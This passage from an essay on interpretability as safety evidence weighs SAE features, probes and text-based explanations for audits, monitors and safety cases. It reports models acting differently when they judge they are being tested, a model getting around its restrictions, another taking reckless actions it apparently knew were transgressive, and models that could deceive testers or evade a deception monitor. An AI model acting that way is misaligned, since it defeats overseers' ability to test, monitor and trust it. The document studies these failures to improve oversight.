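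It isn't obvious whether evaluation awareness makes a model look safer or less safe in tests. When Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse. This suggests that audits make the model look somewhat better than it is. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong purpose moved the results the opposite way from the right one. What matters may therefore be what the model takes the test to be about, which a feature for "this is a test" could miss even if it were perfectly described.

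### Evidence for each use

| Evidence | Search for leads | Monitoring | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates of the features used | Few enough false alarms to review | Both error rates | Miss rate, with its uncertainty |
| Tests on data like real use | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
| Coverage | Needed only if the search finds nothing | For each behaviour monitored | For every harm the argument rules out |
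| Causal tests | Before explaining behaviour by the feature | Only if the system also changes the feature | For any claim about what the feature does |
| Replication by another team | Optional | Useful | Essential |
| Comparison with a probe | Useful | Essential | Essential |

Monitoring doesn't need a causal test, because a feature can be a reliable warning without causing what it warns of. But it does need a lot of harmless data. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would require testing it on about 30,000 harmless inputs without a single alarm.

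A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from examples with and without a concept. It needs no description, and researchers can measure its error rates directly. SAE features have the advantage of existing before anyone has collected examples, so they may reveal something nobody thought to look for. But once a team has enough known cases to measure a feature's error rates, it can also train a probe on half of them and compare the probe with the feature on the rest. It could use Anthropic's contrasting texts for this as well. The probe won't necessarily be more accurate. In the Mythos Preview audits, a probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the text method. Without transcripts where the truth is known, researchers can't tell from that disagreement which of the two was wrong.

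Replication is the hardest item to get, since outsiders rarely have the activations of an unreleased model. In 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage, with access to evidence that the public version left out. METR agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees during development. Apollo is working to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a team that gets only the finished model's answers can't check a claim about the model's features.

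### Are descriptions ready for this?

Lan and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on these findings in medical AI, autonomous systems and similar uses, because the people responsible cannot certify that a finding is valid. For SAE features, they ask auditors to check recall, since a feature that seems to represent a concept may stay inactive on some of its cases. Lee and colleagues object that changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and does not rule out rival explanations. Suppose all the doctors in a set of test sentences are men. A neuron active on every one of them might respond to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would suggest that a translation model picks a gender by profession. Van der Ben and colleagues found poor repeatability, which strengthens these objections because a feature that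 looks well described in one draw may not in the next.

The case for using descriptions now is that an unreliable lead can still be useful if someone checks it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the text method that Anthropic used alongside its features. The method describes a whole set of activations instead of a single unit, and its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It still helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the team supported its findings with independent methods. In tests with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that had the tool did better than those without it. Barez and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that behavioural tests can miss a model that deceives its testers, but that it isn't clear current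 work on internals is sufficient to catch one either.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the objections are to conclusions that rest on descriptions alone. A "security bypass" feature led Anthropic to a transcript in which the model got around its restrictions. The transcript showed the commands, so the finding would stand even if the feature's label were wrong. A claim about something the model never wrote, such as unspoken awareness of a test, is much harder to confirm, because the other methods use the same activations and may share the same errors. For example, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes reckless actions, but someone reading the transcripts can confirm only the actions.

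The evidence required should depend on how much harm an error would do. A wrong lead wastes some of a reviewer's time, so a feature with an untested label is good enough to start from, provided nobody treats an empty search as evidence of safety. A monitor that automatically blocks requests needs a measured false-alarm rate, because a 5% rate would block 50,000 of every million harmless requests. A decision to release a dangerous model because its deception features stayed inactive would need everything in the last column of the table, including tests against models that try to hide. All three uses also require testing the features on the version of the model that people will use, and keeping their activations out of the training signal, which Anthropic says it did. A model trained to keep a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.
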